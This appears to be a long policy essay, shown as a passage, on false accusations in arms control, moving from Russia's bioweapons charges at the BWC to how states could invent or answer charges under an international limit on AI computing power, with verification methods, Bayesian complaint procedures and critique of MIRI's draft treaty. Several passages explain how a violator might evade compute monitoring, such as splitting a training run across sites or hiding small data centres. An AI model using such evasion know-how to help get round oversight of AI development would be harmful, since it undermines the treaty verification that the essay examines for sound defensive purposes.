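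Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in 2020. They lowered belief in false claims by about 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. But two weeks is much shorter than a year, so a charge that returns every October would need a fresh answer each time.

Rebuttals rarely seem to strengthen the beliefs they attack, though some diplomats may worry that they will. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that had this effect. In an earlier experiment, which Nyhan and Reifler published in 2010, conservative Americans did become more convinced that Iraq had had forbidden weapons after reading a correction.

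The evidence on timing is less encouraging for governments that hope to answer a charge in advance. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, and told some of them which were which before, during or after reading. A week later, people told after reading made 25.3 per cent fewer mistakes than people who had not been told, while those told before reading made only 5.7 per cent fewer. But the early warnings only labelled headlines as true or false, and a briefing that explains what a laboratory does, or how an accuser usually argues, might work better.

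All these experiments measured what ordinary people believe. Diplomats vote on instructions from their governments, which may give alliances and trade more weight than evidence, so the results are a better guide to persuading journalists and voters than to winning a vote in Geneva.

### Choosing a response

Silence takes up no conference time and is often reasonable for governments that are not accused, but others can interpret it as they like. Lentzos and Francese suggest that the ten abstentions in the Security Council could be understood as a collective protest against Russia, though they acknowledge that some might see support or indecision. Silence is riskier for the accused government, which has a duty to respond, because Ryabkov and others present it as an inability to answer.

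Most of Russia's critics at the 2022 conference dismissed the charge in short statements. These put their opposition on record, but Sundelson and colleagues doubt that they did much to counter the charge, because they offered no explanation. When most of the speakers come from Western and Eastern European countries, such statements may also strengthen Russia's claim that only the West disagrees. One short statement by countries from several regions, referring to the written answers, would take less time and be harder to portray as a Western campaign.

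The accused should give a full rebuttal once, at the first hearing, and publish it with each answer numbered. When the accuser repeats an old question, a delegate can cite the number instead of answering again. The rebuttal must also admit the awkward facts, such as the Pentagon's payments and the army laboratories. If it leaves them out, someone will later present them as a discovery, as Gabbard did with the funding.

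Publishing information in advance gives everyone a dated record to compare with a later accusation, though it will not stop a determined accuser, who can take documents from public websites and call them secret. A government that pays for laboratories abroad could publish a yearly list of them, with their owners and the purpose of the work, and leave out details that would help a thief. Sundelson and colleagues also recommend briefing delegates before meetings on the arguments Russia is likely to use. They want countries from the Global South to help lead this work, so that Russia cannot easily dismiss it as Western propaganda.

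Siegmann proposed in 2024 that members limit a state's ability to repeat allegations they have already discussed at a formal consultative meeting. Sundelson and colleagues like the idea but see little chance of consensus, since Russia would have to agree. The limit could also protect a real violator, as could the ban on reused evidence that Zanders proposes.

A safer rule would let the accuser return whenever it can name a new fact and explain how that fact weakens an earlier answer. The members would reject a new document that contained no such fact. Gabbard's release would not have reopened the case, because she reported no fact about weapons. A purchase order for industrial fermenters at one of the 46 facilities would have reopened it, even if Russia had supplied the order.

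Until members agree on such a rule, a chair could informally ask what new fact supports an old charge before giving it time on the agenda. Russia could refuse to answer and raise a point of order, but that would give other delegations a good reason to keep their replies short.

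## Charges a state could invent under a limit on AI computing power

No treaty limiting AI computing power is in force, so no state has yet accused another of breaking one. But one can infer the likely charges from what members would have to declare and what monitoring equipment they would have to accept.

| Charge | What an accuser might show | What would refute it | What the refutation could expose |
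|---|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre secretly did a forbidden training run | Power records, leaked files, a defector | A full account of the chips' working hours, with some of the work repeated as a check | Models, code and training data |
| The accused has undeclared chips | Sales records that don't match its declaration | The chips, counted where they stand | Who owns the chips and where they are |
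| The accused has a hidden data centre | Satellite or heat images, unexplained power use | A visit, if the accuser names a site | The building's real purpose |
| The accused tampered with monitoring equipment | A broken seal, missing footage, odd readings | Other instruments that support the declaration | How inspectors detect tampering |
| The monitoring equipment spies on its host | A known flaw or an undocumented function | Open designs and random teardowns | The manufacturer's designs |

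### What members would declare

Baker and colleagues propose that organisations with large numbers of AI chips declare the chips and the work done on them. A cheat could misdescribe a training run, truthfully declare a run that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run undeclared work on declared chips, or hide other chips. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and argue that each could eventually catch all four kinds of cheating on its own.

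They ask mainly whether the layers would catch a cheat. An innocent state needs evidence that it can produce when someone accuses it and that a hostile government would find hard to dismiss. The layers differ a good deal in how well they would provide it:

| Layer | What exists now | Could an innocent state use it to clear itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which would sign records of each chip's work | Limited versions, probably open to hacking | Yes, for declared chips, if others trust the chips |
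| Taps that sample the data passing between chips | Mostly proposals; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Yes, for declared sites |
| Sensors that record power use and similar signs, combined with re-running declared work | Power meters; the method for interpreting them is unfinished | Partly; an inefficient operator could fail |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in other fields | Weakly, because silence proves little |
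| Interviews with staff | In use in other fields | Weakly, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | In use | Only if another state vouches for it |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They thought in November 2024 that secure ways for chips to report their own location were at least two years away, but inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. An innocent state could therefore admit inspectors without waiting for new hardware, though they would see more of its secrets.

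Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect known methods to be technically sufficient for the first two tasks, partly because inspectors could shut down a monitored site, or governments could halt chip production, if all else failed. But a shutdown only prevents future violations, so a state accused of a forbidden run last month would still need records of what its chips did to answer the charge.

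### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a data centre's chips did with the work its declared projects needed. If the totals nearly match, the chips could not also have run a large secret project.

Neither total is easy to find. A meter can show that a chip was running, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that the share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves can range from below 1 per cent to around 90. One of their methods credits each declared project with only the time it would have needed if the operator had run it efficiently:

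chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose that meters record 7 million chip-hours at a data centre where each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The operator declares a single training run of 10²⁵ operations. The declaration is true, and the chips ran at about 40 per cent efficiency. If inspectors assume 50 per cent, they will calculate that the run needed only about 5.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 1.4 million, a fifth of the total, will look like time spent on a secret project. At 50 per cent efficiency, that project could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

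This gap would support a charge only if the limit were low. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run under the lowest limit but not under the others. Under a low limit, an accuser could use the inspectors' own figures against an innocent state with mediocre engineers.

Baker and colleagues recognise that honest operators could fail. They suggest that inspectors assume an efficiency achievable in practice and help operators reach it. Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from power use, or check whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. Both methods have their own errors, because power use varies with the type of work, the cooling and the age of the chips. The weather can also matter. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by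 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

### A forbidden run in a declared data centre

Accounting works only if the declared project took place. To check this, inspectors would re-run randomly chosen pieces of it and see whether they got roughly the same results. They would need a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides had secured. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building one as work still to be done.

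An honest operator could also fail this test, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the same program can give slightly different answers. An operator that is only using a finished model can avoid this by recording the random choices and doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. For training, inspectors might have to accept small differences.

The operator must also have kept its data. Some AI companies let customers opt out of having their prompts stored, and Baker and colleagues suggest a storage period of perhaps a few days when inspectors find no discrepancy. These limits protect privacy, but a state accused in June of a violation in January might have nothing left to re-run. Storing the data costs roughly 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. Keeping a small random sample for longer would be a reasonable compromise, though inspectors would need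 to be sure that the operator had not chosen the sample.

An accuser might cite power records that show a data centre at full load for weeks, but permitted training can produce the same records, as can work unrelated to AI, such as weather simulation. A leaked file would be easier to test if it named a place, a date and a number of chips, because inspectors could compare these details with their readings. A mismatch would seriously weaken the charge, but a match would not prove the file genuine, because a forger who had seen the readings could have made the file fit them.

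A defector's story is easier to check when it describes a big project. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, so a secret project of that size should involve many other people whom inspectors could interview. But interviews with hundreds of engineers who saw nothing cannot rule out a secret team of twenty, and AI may reduce the number of people such work needs. Baker and colleagues favour rewards for whistleblowers but warn that money could encourage false allegations, so they suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation.

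The trusted cluster could protect the operator's secrets by giving inspectors only a yes or no on compliance. The accuser could then claim that someone had rigged its computers. A more detailed answer would be more persuasive but might reveal how the accused trains its models. Baker and colleagues would let inspectors ask for more information in steps and see the operator's code only at a late step.

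Scher and Thiergart describe a method that could avoid much of this trouble. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to the outside. Each group could answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. An operator could then show inspectors the cables and keep its code private. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology. The method would suit data centres that only run finished models, but a company training a permitted model would still need fast connections.

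### Undeclared chips

The public record of who owns AI chips already has gaps that an accuser could exploit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others and leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

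An accuser could present those million chips as evidence of a secret stockpile, but missing records don't show who has the chips. Some may belong to small companies that nobody has counted, and others may be in warehouses or broken.

A dispute about Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, shows how hard it is to settle such a question from outside. American authorities began investigating the company in 2024 on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The suspected offence was a breach of American export rules, not a treaty. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In October 2026 the New York Times cited unnamed American intelligence sources who said an executive linked to the company had passed information to Beijing. Yeni Şafak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's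 Jensen Huang* reports that China rejected this as speculation, and that an Nvidia spokesman said the company had looked into the smuggling claims the year before and disproved them. China later repeated that the spying allegation was a smear, according to Associated Press' *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

The spying allegation, even if true, wouldn't show that any chip was smuggled. Nvidia's denial is also weak evidence, because the company profits from the sales. A better test would be to compare the serial numbers of the chips that Megaspeed bought with those in its data centres. American officials may have done this, but they told Nvidia's lawyer that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an open investigation.

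A compute regime could make such tests routine for new chips. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. A state accused of hiding new chips could then produce the record and show inspectors the chips. Older chips are harder to account for because there are millions and, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked them centrally. A state can show inspectors every old chip it admits to having, but this doesn't prove it has no others.

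Such a count would reveal where the chips are and who owns them. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than information about models and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

### A hidden data centre

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

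These clues can also lead an honest analyst to the wrong building. A heat image shows that a building is giving off heat, but not what is producing it. Like AI data centres, cryptocurrency mines use power day and night, and the American government has identified 137 of them in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. An accuser could therefore put a false caption on a real image instead of forging one.

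Governments have also published images that outside analysts judged to be altered. In July 2014, after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, the Russian defence ministry released satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same places and concluded in 2015 that the ministry had misdated and altered them. Experts criticised the software Bellingcat used to detect editing, but its comparison of vegetation and ground markings did not depend on that software. AI makes convincing forgeries easier to produce. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues used it to generate satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, with the visual features of Seattle or Beijing.

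Other governments can check a suspicious image if they know the place and date, because another satellite may have photographed the same spot. If the accuser gives coordinates, inspectors can also visit, as they did when Russia made its dirty bomb charge. The site might hold a bank's computers or a secret government network. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of such sensitive sites, so even an innocent state might refuse a visit.

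A charge that names no site is far harder to answer. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even without concealment, detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. If a government is trying to hide its chips, they think nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. An accuser could therefore allege a secret data centre somewhere in a large country, and neither the accused nor the inspectors could show that it didn't exist.

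The accuser could also allege several small sites instead of one large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that improved methods of distributed training may let 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000. Each of the smaller centres would use only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

Counting chips is a better defence than searching buildings, because a hidden data centre cannot contain more chips than are missing from the records. If a regime had accounted for all but 5,000 of the world's AI chips, a secret site with 100,000 could not exist unless someone had also built a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible now and probably for several more years. But about a million chips are unaccounted for, so counting cannot yet refute even a charge about a very large site.

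Progress in AI would gradually weaken this defence. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would need about 1,000 two years later. A few thousand missing chips might not matter when an agreement began, but could support a serious charge two years later even if the accused had done nothing new.

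### Tampered monitoring equipment

Seals break and cameras fail without anyone tampering with them. A state that reports such a fault will still have trouble proving its innocence, because it controls the building and could have caused the damage.

An accuser could also point to real weaknesses in the equipment. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security chip with a high official certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Such flaws show that someone could have tampered with similar equipment, but they don't show that the accused did.

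The best defence against a false charge is a set of independent instruments. Suppose a camera stops for an hour while the seals stay intact and both the power meter and the network tap record the declared work. To cheat during that hour, a state would have had to defeat all of them at once. This argument fails if the instruments share a supplier or a flaw, so members should buy them from different manufacturers.

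The accusing state might itself have caused the fault. Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain a hidden function for sabotage, and suggest keeping such devices off the internet so that nobody could send a signal to many of them at once. Inspectors investigating a suspicious fault will have to examine the device as well as the people who guarded it. They should not publish every test, because a future cheat could learn from the details.

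### Monitoring equipment that spies on its host

A host country might claim that the inspectors' equipment steals secrets or gives a foreign government control over the host's chips. A violator could invent such a charge as an excuse to remove the equipment, but a real back door would be a serious threat.

China raised a similar suspicion about ordinary chips in a dispute with Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers to require tracking in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked the company to explain the risks and submit documents,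 according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors for remote access or control. The Independent's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* notes that the summons came about two weeks after the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume. In May, American lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have mechanisms for detecting smuggling. Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, had said that many chips, including Nvidia's, already had the technology to verify their location, according to the Vietnamese technology report *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao* from dientuungdung.vn.

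The regulator had a fair reason to ask, since an American lawmaker had said that American chips can reveal their location. Foster's claim and Nvidia's denial could both be correct, because a chip might report its location without letting anyone control it or shut it down remotely. The regulator's statement, as TRT World quotes it, describes no test of an H20.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, later claimed that hardware back doors might let someone turn off the H20 remotely. dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc* reports that the account also criticised the chip's performance and environmental record and advised Chinese consumers to avoid it. Nvidia again denied that there were any back doors. The extra complaints suggest the account wanted to discourage sales, but they don't show that the regulator's original question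 was insincere.

In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell China a stronger chip, the H200. The Straits Times reports that by May 2026 American officials had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. But Nvidia said in an August 2026 filing that it had sold China only a small number of H200s because the Chinese government restricted such sales, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. The restrictions are consistent with a real fear of back doors, but also with a desire to help Chinese chipmakers, and we can't tell from them whether the H20 had a back door.

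Nvidia would find it hard to prove that its H20 chips can't be shut off remotely. It could publish the design, but outside experts would have to confirm that the finished chips matched it, and Baker and colleagues list this kind of check as an unsolved problem. Publication would also give competitors valuable secrets. A simpler test would be to run some chips for months without an outside connection. This could expose chips that need regular permission to keep working, but not chips that shut off only when they receive a secret command.

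Simple monitoring devices should be easier to clear of suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on an open design and that the host scan the devices and take apart a random sample. The host could also limit how much data each device sends out. A power meter that inspectors read on site, under the host's supervision, would be hard to use to steal a model. These measures would not clear a device whose advertised purpose included control.

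Some proposed AI chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a licence confirming that their owner was obeying the agreement. An accusation that foreigners could disable such chips might be true even if nobody had cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, the host country's own chips could issue the licences while inspectors watched, so that they could see which chips were running but could not turn them off.

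## A complaint procedure for a limit on AI computing power

Members of a compute regime would have to decide how seriously to take a charge before anyone visited a data centre. They could not inspect every time a rival complained, but they also could not ignore complaints from governments they distrust, because those complaints may be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, helps show how much weight a charge deserves.

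### How far a charge should move belief

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. Before anyone complains, the chance that a particular state has broken the limit is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. A sincere accuser would complain in 60 per cent of cases with a violation and, by mistake, in 3 per cent of cases without one. A complaint is therefore 20 times as likely if the state has broken the limit, and it raises the odds to 20 to 19, a chance of 51 per cent.

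Now suppose there is an even chance that the accuser is in bad faith, and that a bad-faith accuser would make the charge 60 per cent of the time whether or not a violation occurred. If the accused is innocent, the chance of a charge rises to 31.5 per cent, the average of 3 and 60. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 1.9, and the charge raises the chance of a violation only from 5 to 9 per cent.

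Independent evidence can make up for the accuser's poor reputation. A third country might have a satellite image that is ten times as likely if the charge is true:

| What members know about the accuser | Chance of a violation after the charge | Chance after the charge and the image |
|---|---|---|
| It is sincere | 51 per cent | 91 per cent |
| There is an even chance of bad faith | 9 per cent | 50 per cent |
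| It is certainly in bad faith | 5 per cent | 34 per cent |

Even a known liar's charge would deserve attention if such an image supported it, but the image has to be independent of the charge. If the accuser made the charge because it had seen the same image, members who counted both would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

Repeating a charge adds no evidence either. An observer who treated each repetition of the doubtful charge as new evidence would raise their estimate from 5 per cent to 9, then to 16, 27 and 41, and to 57 per cent after hearing it five times.

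A 9 per cent chance of a violation can still justify an inspection, because it is roughly the threshold in the earlier example, where missing a violation was ten times as bad as inspecting an innocent state. Members therefore cannot safely dismiss a charge just because they half suspect the accuser of lying.

### When charges outnumber inspections

A government could exploit that caution by filing so many charges that inspectors had no time for the true ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that members file 40 charges in a year, of which 4 are true. Inspectors can make 10 visits, each of which settles whether a charge is true. If they choose at random, they will find one violation on average and have a 30 per cent chance of finding none.

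A desk review, in which technical staff examine the evidence for each charge without visiting the site, would help a lot. If the staff passed 90 per cent of the true charges and 20 per cent of the false ones, about 3.6 true and 7.2 false charges a year would reach the inspectors. That is slightly more than the inspectors can handle, so they would find about 3.3 violations. The review would also reject 0.4 true charges a year, or one real violator every two and a half years.

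A stricter review could do worse. If it passed half of the true charges and 5 per cent of the false ones, about four cases would go forward. Inspectors would find two violations and leave six visits unused. The reviewers should therefore rank the charges and let inspectors work down the list, so that a weak charge waits until a visit is available instead of being dismissed.

Ranking charges cannot defeat an accuser who keeps filing false ones. If the number of charges doubled to 80 and still only 4 were true, inspectors using the original review would find about 1.9 violations. Members could cap each state at five charges a year, but an accuser could get round the cap by having allies file charges too. Russia and the seven states that joined its statement in 2022 could have filed 40 between them. A cap could also stop an honest state from reporting a sixth suspicion, so it should apply only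 to charges that reviewers have ranked as weak.

### From the charge to the vote

A complaint procedure for a limit on computing power could combine parts of existing treaties with rules suited to chips. It should treat declared data centres and undeclared sites differently. Monitoring equipment in a declared data centre will already have recorded what the chips did, so a week's delay does little harm if the accused has to keep the records. At an undeclared site, a week's warning would give a violator time to remove the chips.

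| Step | Declared data centre | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The accused learns of the charge at once and must keep its records | Only the technical staff learn of the charge |
| Reply | Within 5 days | After inspectors arrive |
| Desk review | Within 7 days of filing | Within 3 days of filing |
| Vote | Within 24 hours of the review | Within 12 hours of the review, while inspectors travel |
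| Entry | Within 24 hours of the vote | Within 24 hours of the vote |
| Published finding | Within 30 days of entry | Within 30 days of entry |

These deadlines are rough guesses. The times for reply and entry come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

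An accuser should have to name the rule allegedly broken, the dates, and either a site or a set of chips. It should also supply at least one piece of evidence that the technical staff can check against a source the accuser does not control. Dated coordinates or the serial numbers of chips missing from the accused's register would qualify, but a claim that a secret data centre exists somewhere in the country would not.

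Without a minimum like this, an accuser could name almost any office building. Scher and colleagues would require members to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group of three servers with eight H100s each would have to be declared.

Even a low minimum standard of evidence would keep some honest accusers from filing a complaint. An intelligence service might learn from an intercepted call that a forbidden training run had taken place, but not where. The service could also lose its source by revealing the call. The accuser could show the evidence to a few technical staff in confidence, but it would have to trust that none of them worked for the accused. A small country without satellites would find the standard harder to meet than China or the United States would. A government with only a hunch should still be able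 to ask a question privately without making a charge.

The accuser should file numbered questions, as suggested earlier for BWC meetings. Questions about computing can be precise, such as how many chip-hours a data centre spent on undeclared work in March. But a violator can answer a precise question truthfully and still mislead. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, a violator could split a run of 2 × 10²⁴ across 20 sites, with 10²³ at each. If asked whether one site had exceeded the limit, it could truthfully say no. The rules should let an accuser ask about several sites together.

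The technical staff would compare the evidence with chip registers, power readings and earlier inspections. They should report how much more likely the evidence would be if the charge were true than if it were false, and leave the accuser's reputation out of that estimate. They would still make mistakes, and their information might be old, since members update their registers only every 90 days under MIRI's draft.

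Governments could also put pressure on the staff. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China, acting together, appoint and can dismiss the head of the technical body. A council of members should therefore be able to overrule the staff, either by ordering an inspection they consider unjustified or by stopping one they recommend.

Suppose the council has 21 members, and the accuser and the accused cannot vote. If the staff recommend an inspection, it should go ahead unless 15 of the other 19 members (just over three-quarters) vote to stop it. If the staff advise against it, ten votes should be enough to order it. A violator would need 15 members on its side to block a well-supported charge. But an accuser with ten supporters could force a rival to accept a pointless inspection, and the threat of costs afterwards might not deter the accuser.

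The confidential procedure for undeclared sites is also vulnerable to leaks, because a council member friendly to the accused could warn it as soon as voting began. MIRI's draft reduces the damage by letting officials watch the site, and search people and vehicles leaving it, during the 24 hours before entry. Inspectors could not stop anyone from deleting files in that time, but a violator would struggle to move thousands of chips unseen.

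Confidentiality would also make the procedure less attractive to an accuser that mainly wants publicity. If an accuser announced its charge about an undeclared site before the vote, it would warn the accused, and members could reasonably ask why it had done so. An honest government might have an answer, such as that the charge had already leaked to the press.

The United States and China may refuse to let other countries vote on inspecting them. Instead, each could let the other carry out a fixed number of inspections a year, with no right to veto them. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 each a year, at sites on agreed lists. A fixed number would discourage frivolous charges, because each wasted visit would leave one fewer for a real suspicion. But a violator could wait to cheat until its rival had used up its visits, so each side should be able to borrow a few from the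 following year.

### Inside the data centre

In MIRI's draft, the accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. This protects an innocent country from spies, but a violator could keep rejecting the most capable inspectors. A better rule would let each side strike a limited number of names from a standing list, with the team drawn by lot from the names that remain.

A state could make a false charge in order to spy. The inspected state would have to open a building that its rival wanted to see, and might have to explain how it trained its models. Inspectors should therefore start with tests that give only a yes or no answer, and ask for more only if the answer leaves a specific doubt. The accuser should receive only the answers to its questions.

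MIRI's draft is weaker on this point. It requires inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Either country could therefore obtain technical information about the other by accusing it of a violation, even if inspectors found none.

Limiting what inspectors see would help some violators, because code that looks harmless in a summary might reveal a forbidden project to someone who could read all of it. A violator could also refuse to show the code. Baker and colleagues suggest that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. This would be fair if the accused member refused every test, but too harsh if it objected to one and offered another that could settle the same question.

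In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the investigating side demand that the accused turn off some or all of its AI chips until the investigation ended. This could stop a dangerous training run, but it would also let a bad-faith accuser halt a competitor's work. Leaving 100,000 H100 chips idle for 30 days would waste about $144 million of computing at $2 per chip per hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. The accused might also lose customers.

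Members should therefore allow a pause only when independent evidence suggests that a violation is under way and that waiting would be dangerous. In most cases, preserving the records and watching the site would be enough. If inspectors took a week to arrive, a real violator would gain a week of training. Members would have to decide whether that was worse than letting rivals shut down each other's data centres.

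Baker and colleagues also mention partial penalties for ambiguous cases, or penalties applied only some of the time, to deter a state from hiding one serious violation behind several doubtful ones. A bad-faith accuser could exploit this by creating doubtful cases against an innocent state. If each of ten ambiguous charges brought a 10 per cent chance of a penalty, the state would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Members should not punish anyone until inspectors have found evidence that the accuser did not supply.

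### After the inspection

The head of the technical body should publish an answer to each numbered question, saying whether the evidence supports the charge, contradicts it or does not settle it. Requiring members to agree on the wording would bring back the deadlock that left the 2022 meeting without a finding. Inspectors who disagree with an answer should be able to add their reasons.

The team should also state in its report what it could not check, because a clean result is more reassuring in some cases than in others. Suppose an inspection would catch 80 per cent of violators and clear 95 per cent of innocent states. A clean result should then reduce a 9 per cent chance of violation to about 2 per cent, but a 50 per cent chance only to about 17 per cent.

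Publishing the gaps in what the technical body could check would show a future violator where to hide. The body could give the most sensitive details only to members' own experts, though others would then have to take part of the result on trust. If it published only the word "cleared", a violator that had escaped detection could cite the report against anyone who raised the matter again.

Under the rule suggested for the BWC, a member could refile a complaint only with a new fact. A compute regime should also allow refiling when there is a better way of analysing old data. Inspectors might learn after two years to recognise a disguised training run in power records that had looked normal. Members would therefore have to keep some records from closed cases, at some risk to their secrets. The rule could still protect a violator for a while, because a rival with a strong suspicion but no new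 fact or method would have to wait.

The case for punishing failed charges depends heavily on how often honest governments make mistakes. With the figures used earlier, a bad-faith accuser is 20 times as likely as a sincere one to accuse an innocent state, so if the two kinds of accuser are equally common, about 95 per cent of failed charges would be in bad faith. Those figures assume that sincere accusers bring charges in 3 per cent of the cases where the state is innocent. If they did so in 20 per cent, a quarter of failed charges would be honest. A government can be badly wrong without lying, as the American charge about yellow rain shows.

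A penalty should therefore depend on what the accuser did. Submitting a document it knew to be forged would be an abuse, as would refusing to accept the result of a test it had proposed. Members should decide after reading the inspectors' report, and neither the accuser nor the accused should vote. The accuser could then have to pay for the inspection and any computing time the accused lost.

A rich state might see the bill as a cheap way to harass a rival, while a poor one might keep quiet about a real violation for fear of paying. The technical staff could also give lower priority to later accusations from a state that had abused the procedure, unless strong independent evidence, such as a good satellite image, supported them. This penalty would affect rich and poor accusers about equally.

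### Disputes in published drafts

Researchers have written more about detecting treaty violations than about handling accusations of them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found challenge inspections in six, but their comparison did not cover dispute resolution.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been a common model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development, took some of its principles from the convention. Scher and colleagues also base the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft on it, but they drop its rule that an inspection goes ahead unless members stop it. They instead require the consensus of an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

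Under MIRI's draft, any member can raise a concern with another. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the accuser can ask the council for help. The council may call closed technical meetings or order inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the violator give up hardware.

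The two most powerful members could therefore each veto an inspection of themselves. If both had to abstain from disputes between them, nobody would be left to vote. Scher and colleagues chose a small council so that it could act quickly, and because no agreement would work without both countries. They also expect each country to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the technical body's data. The accuser would still have that information after a veto, but other members would have to choose between two governments' accounts.

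The draft protects a third country from an invented charge as long as the United States and China disagree about the charge, but much less if they agree, because the accused country has no vote. The draft also sets no penalty for an abusive request.

The stakes would also be higher than in the Ukrainian case. The draft allows a member with "credible evidence" of a dangerous violation to take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the member should try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government.

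A government that invented a charge could claim an emergency and act first. The council would review the action afterwards, but the consensus rule seems to apply to that review, which would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that explicit limits may help prevent misuse. They hope their short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling.

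Members could reduce the danger further by requiring a desk review before any use of force. In urgent cases, the review could take hours instead of days. A country could still attack without waiting for the review, but it would have to explain why it had struck before anyone checked its evidence. The review would also delay action against a violator who really was close to building something dangerous.

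### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on something much more modest. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. They match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

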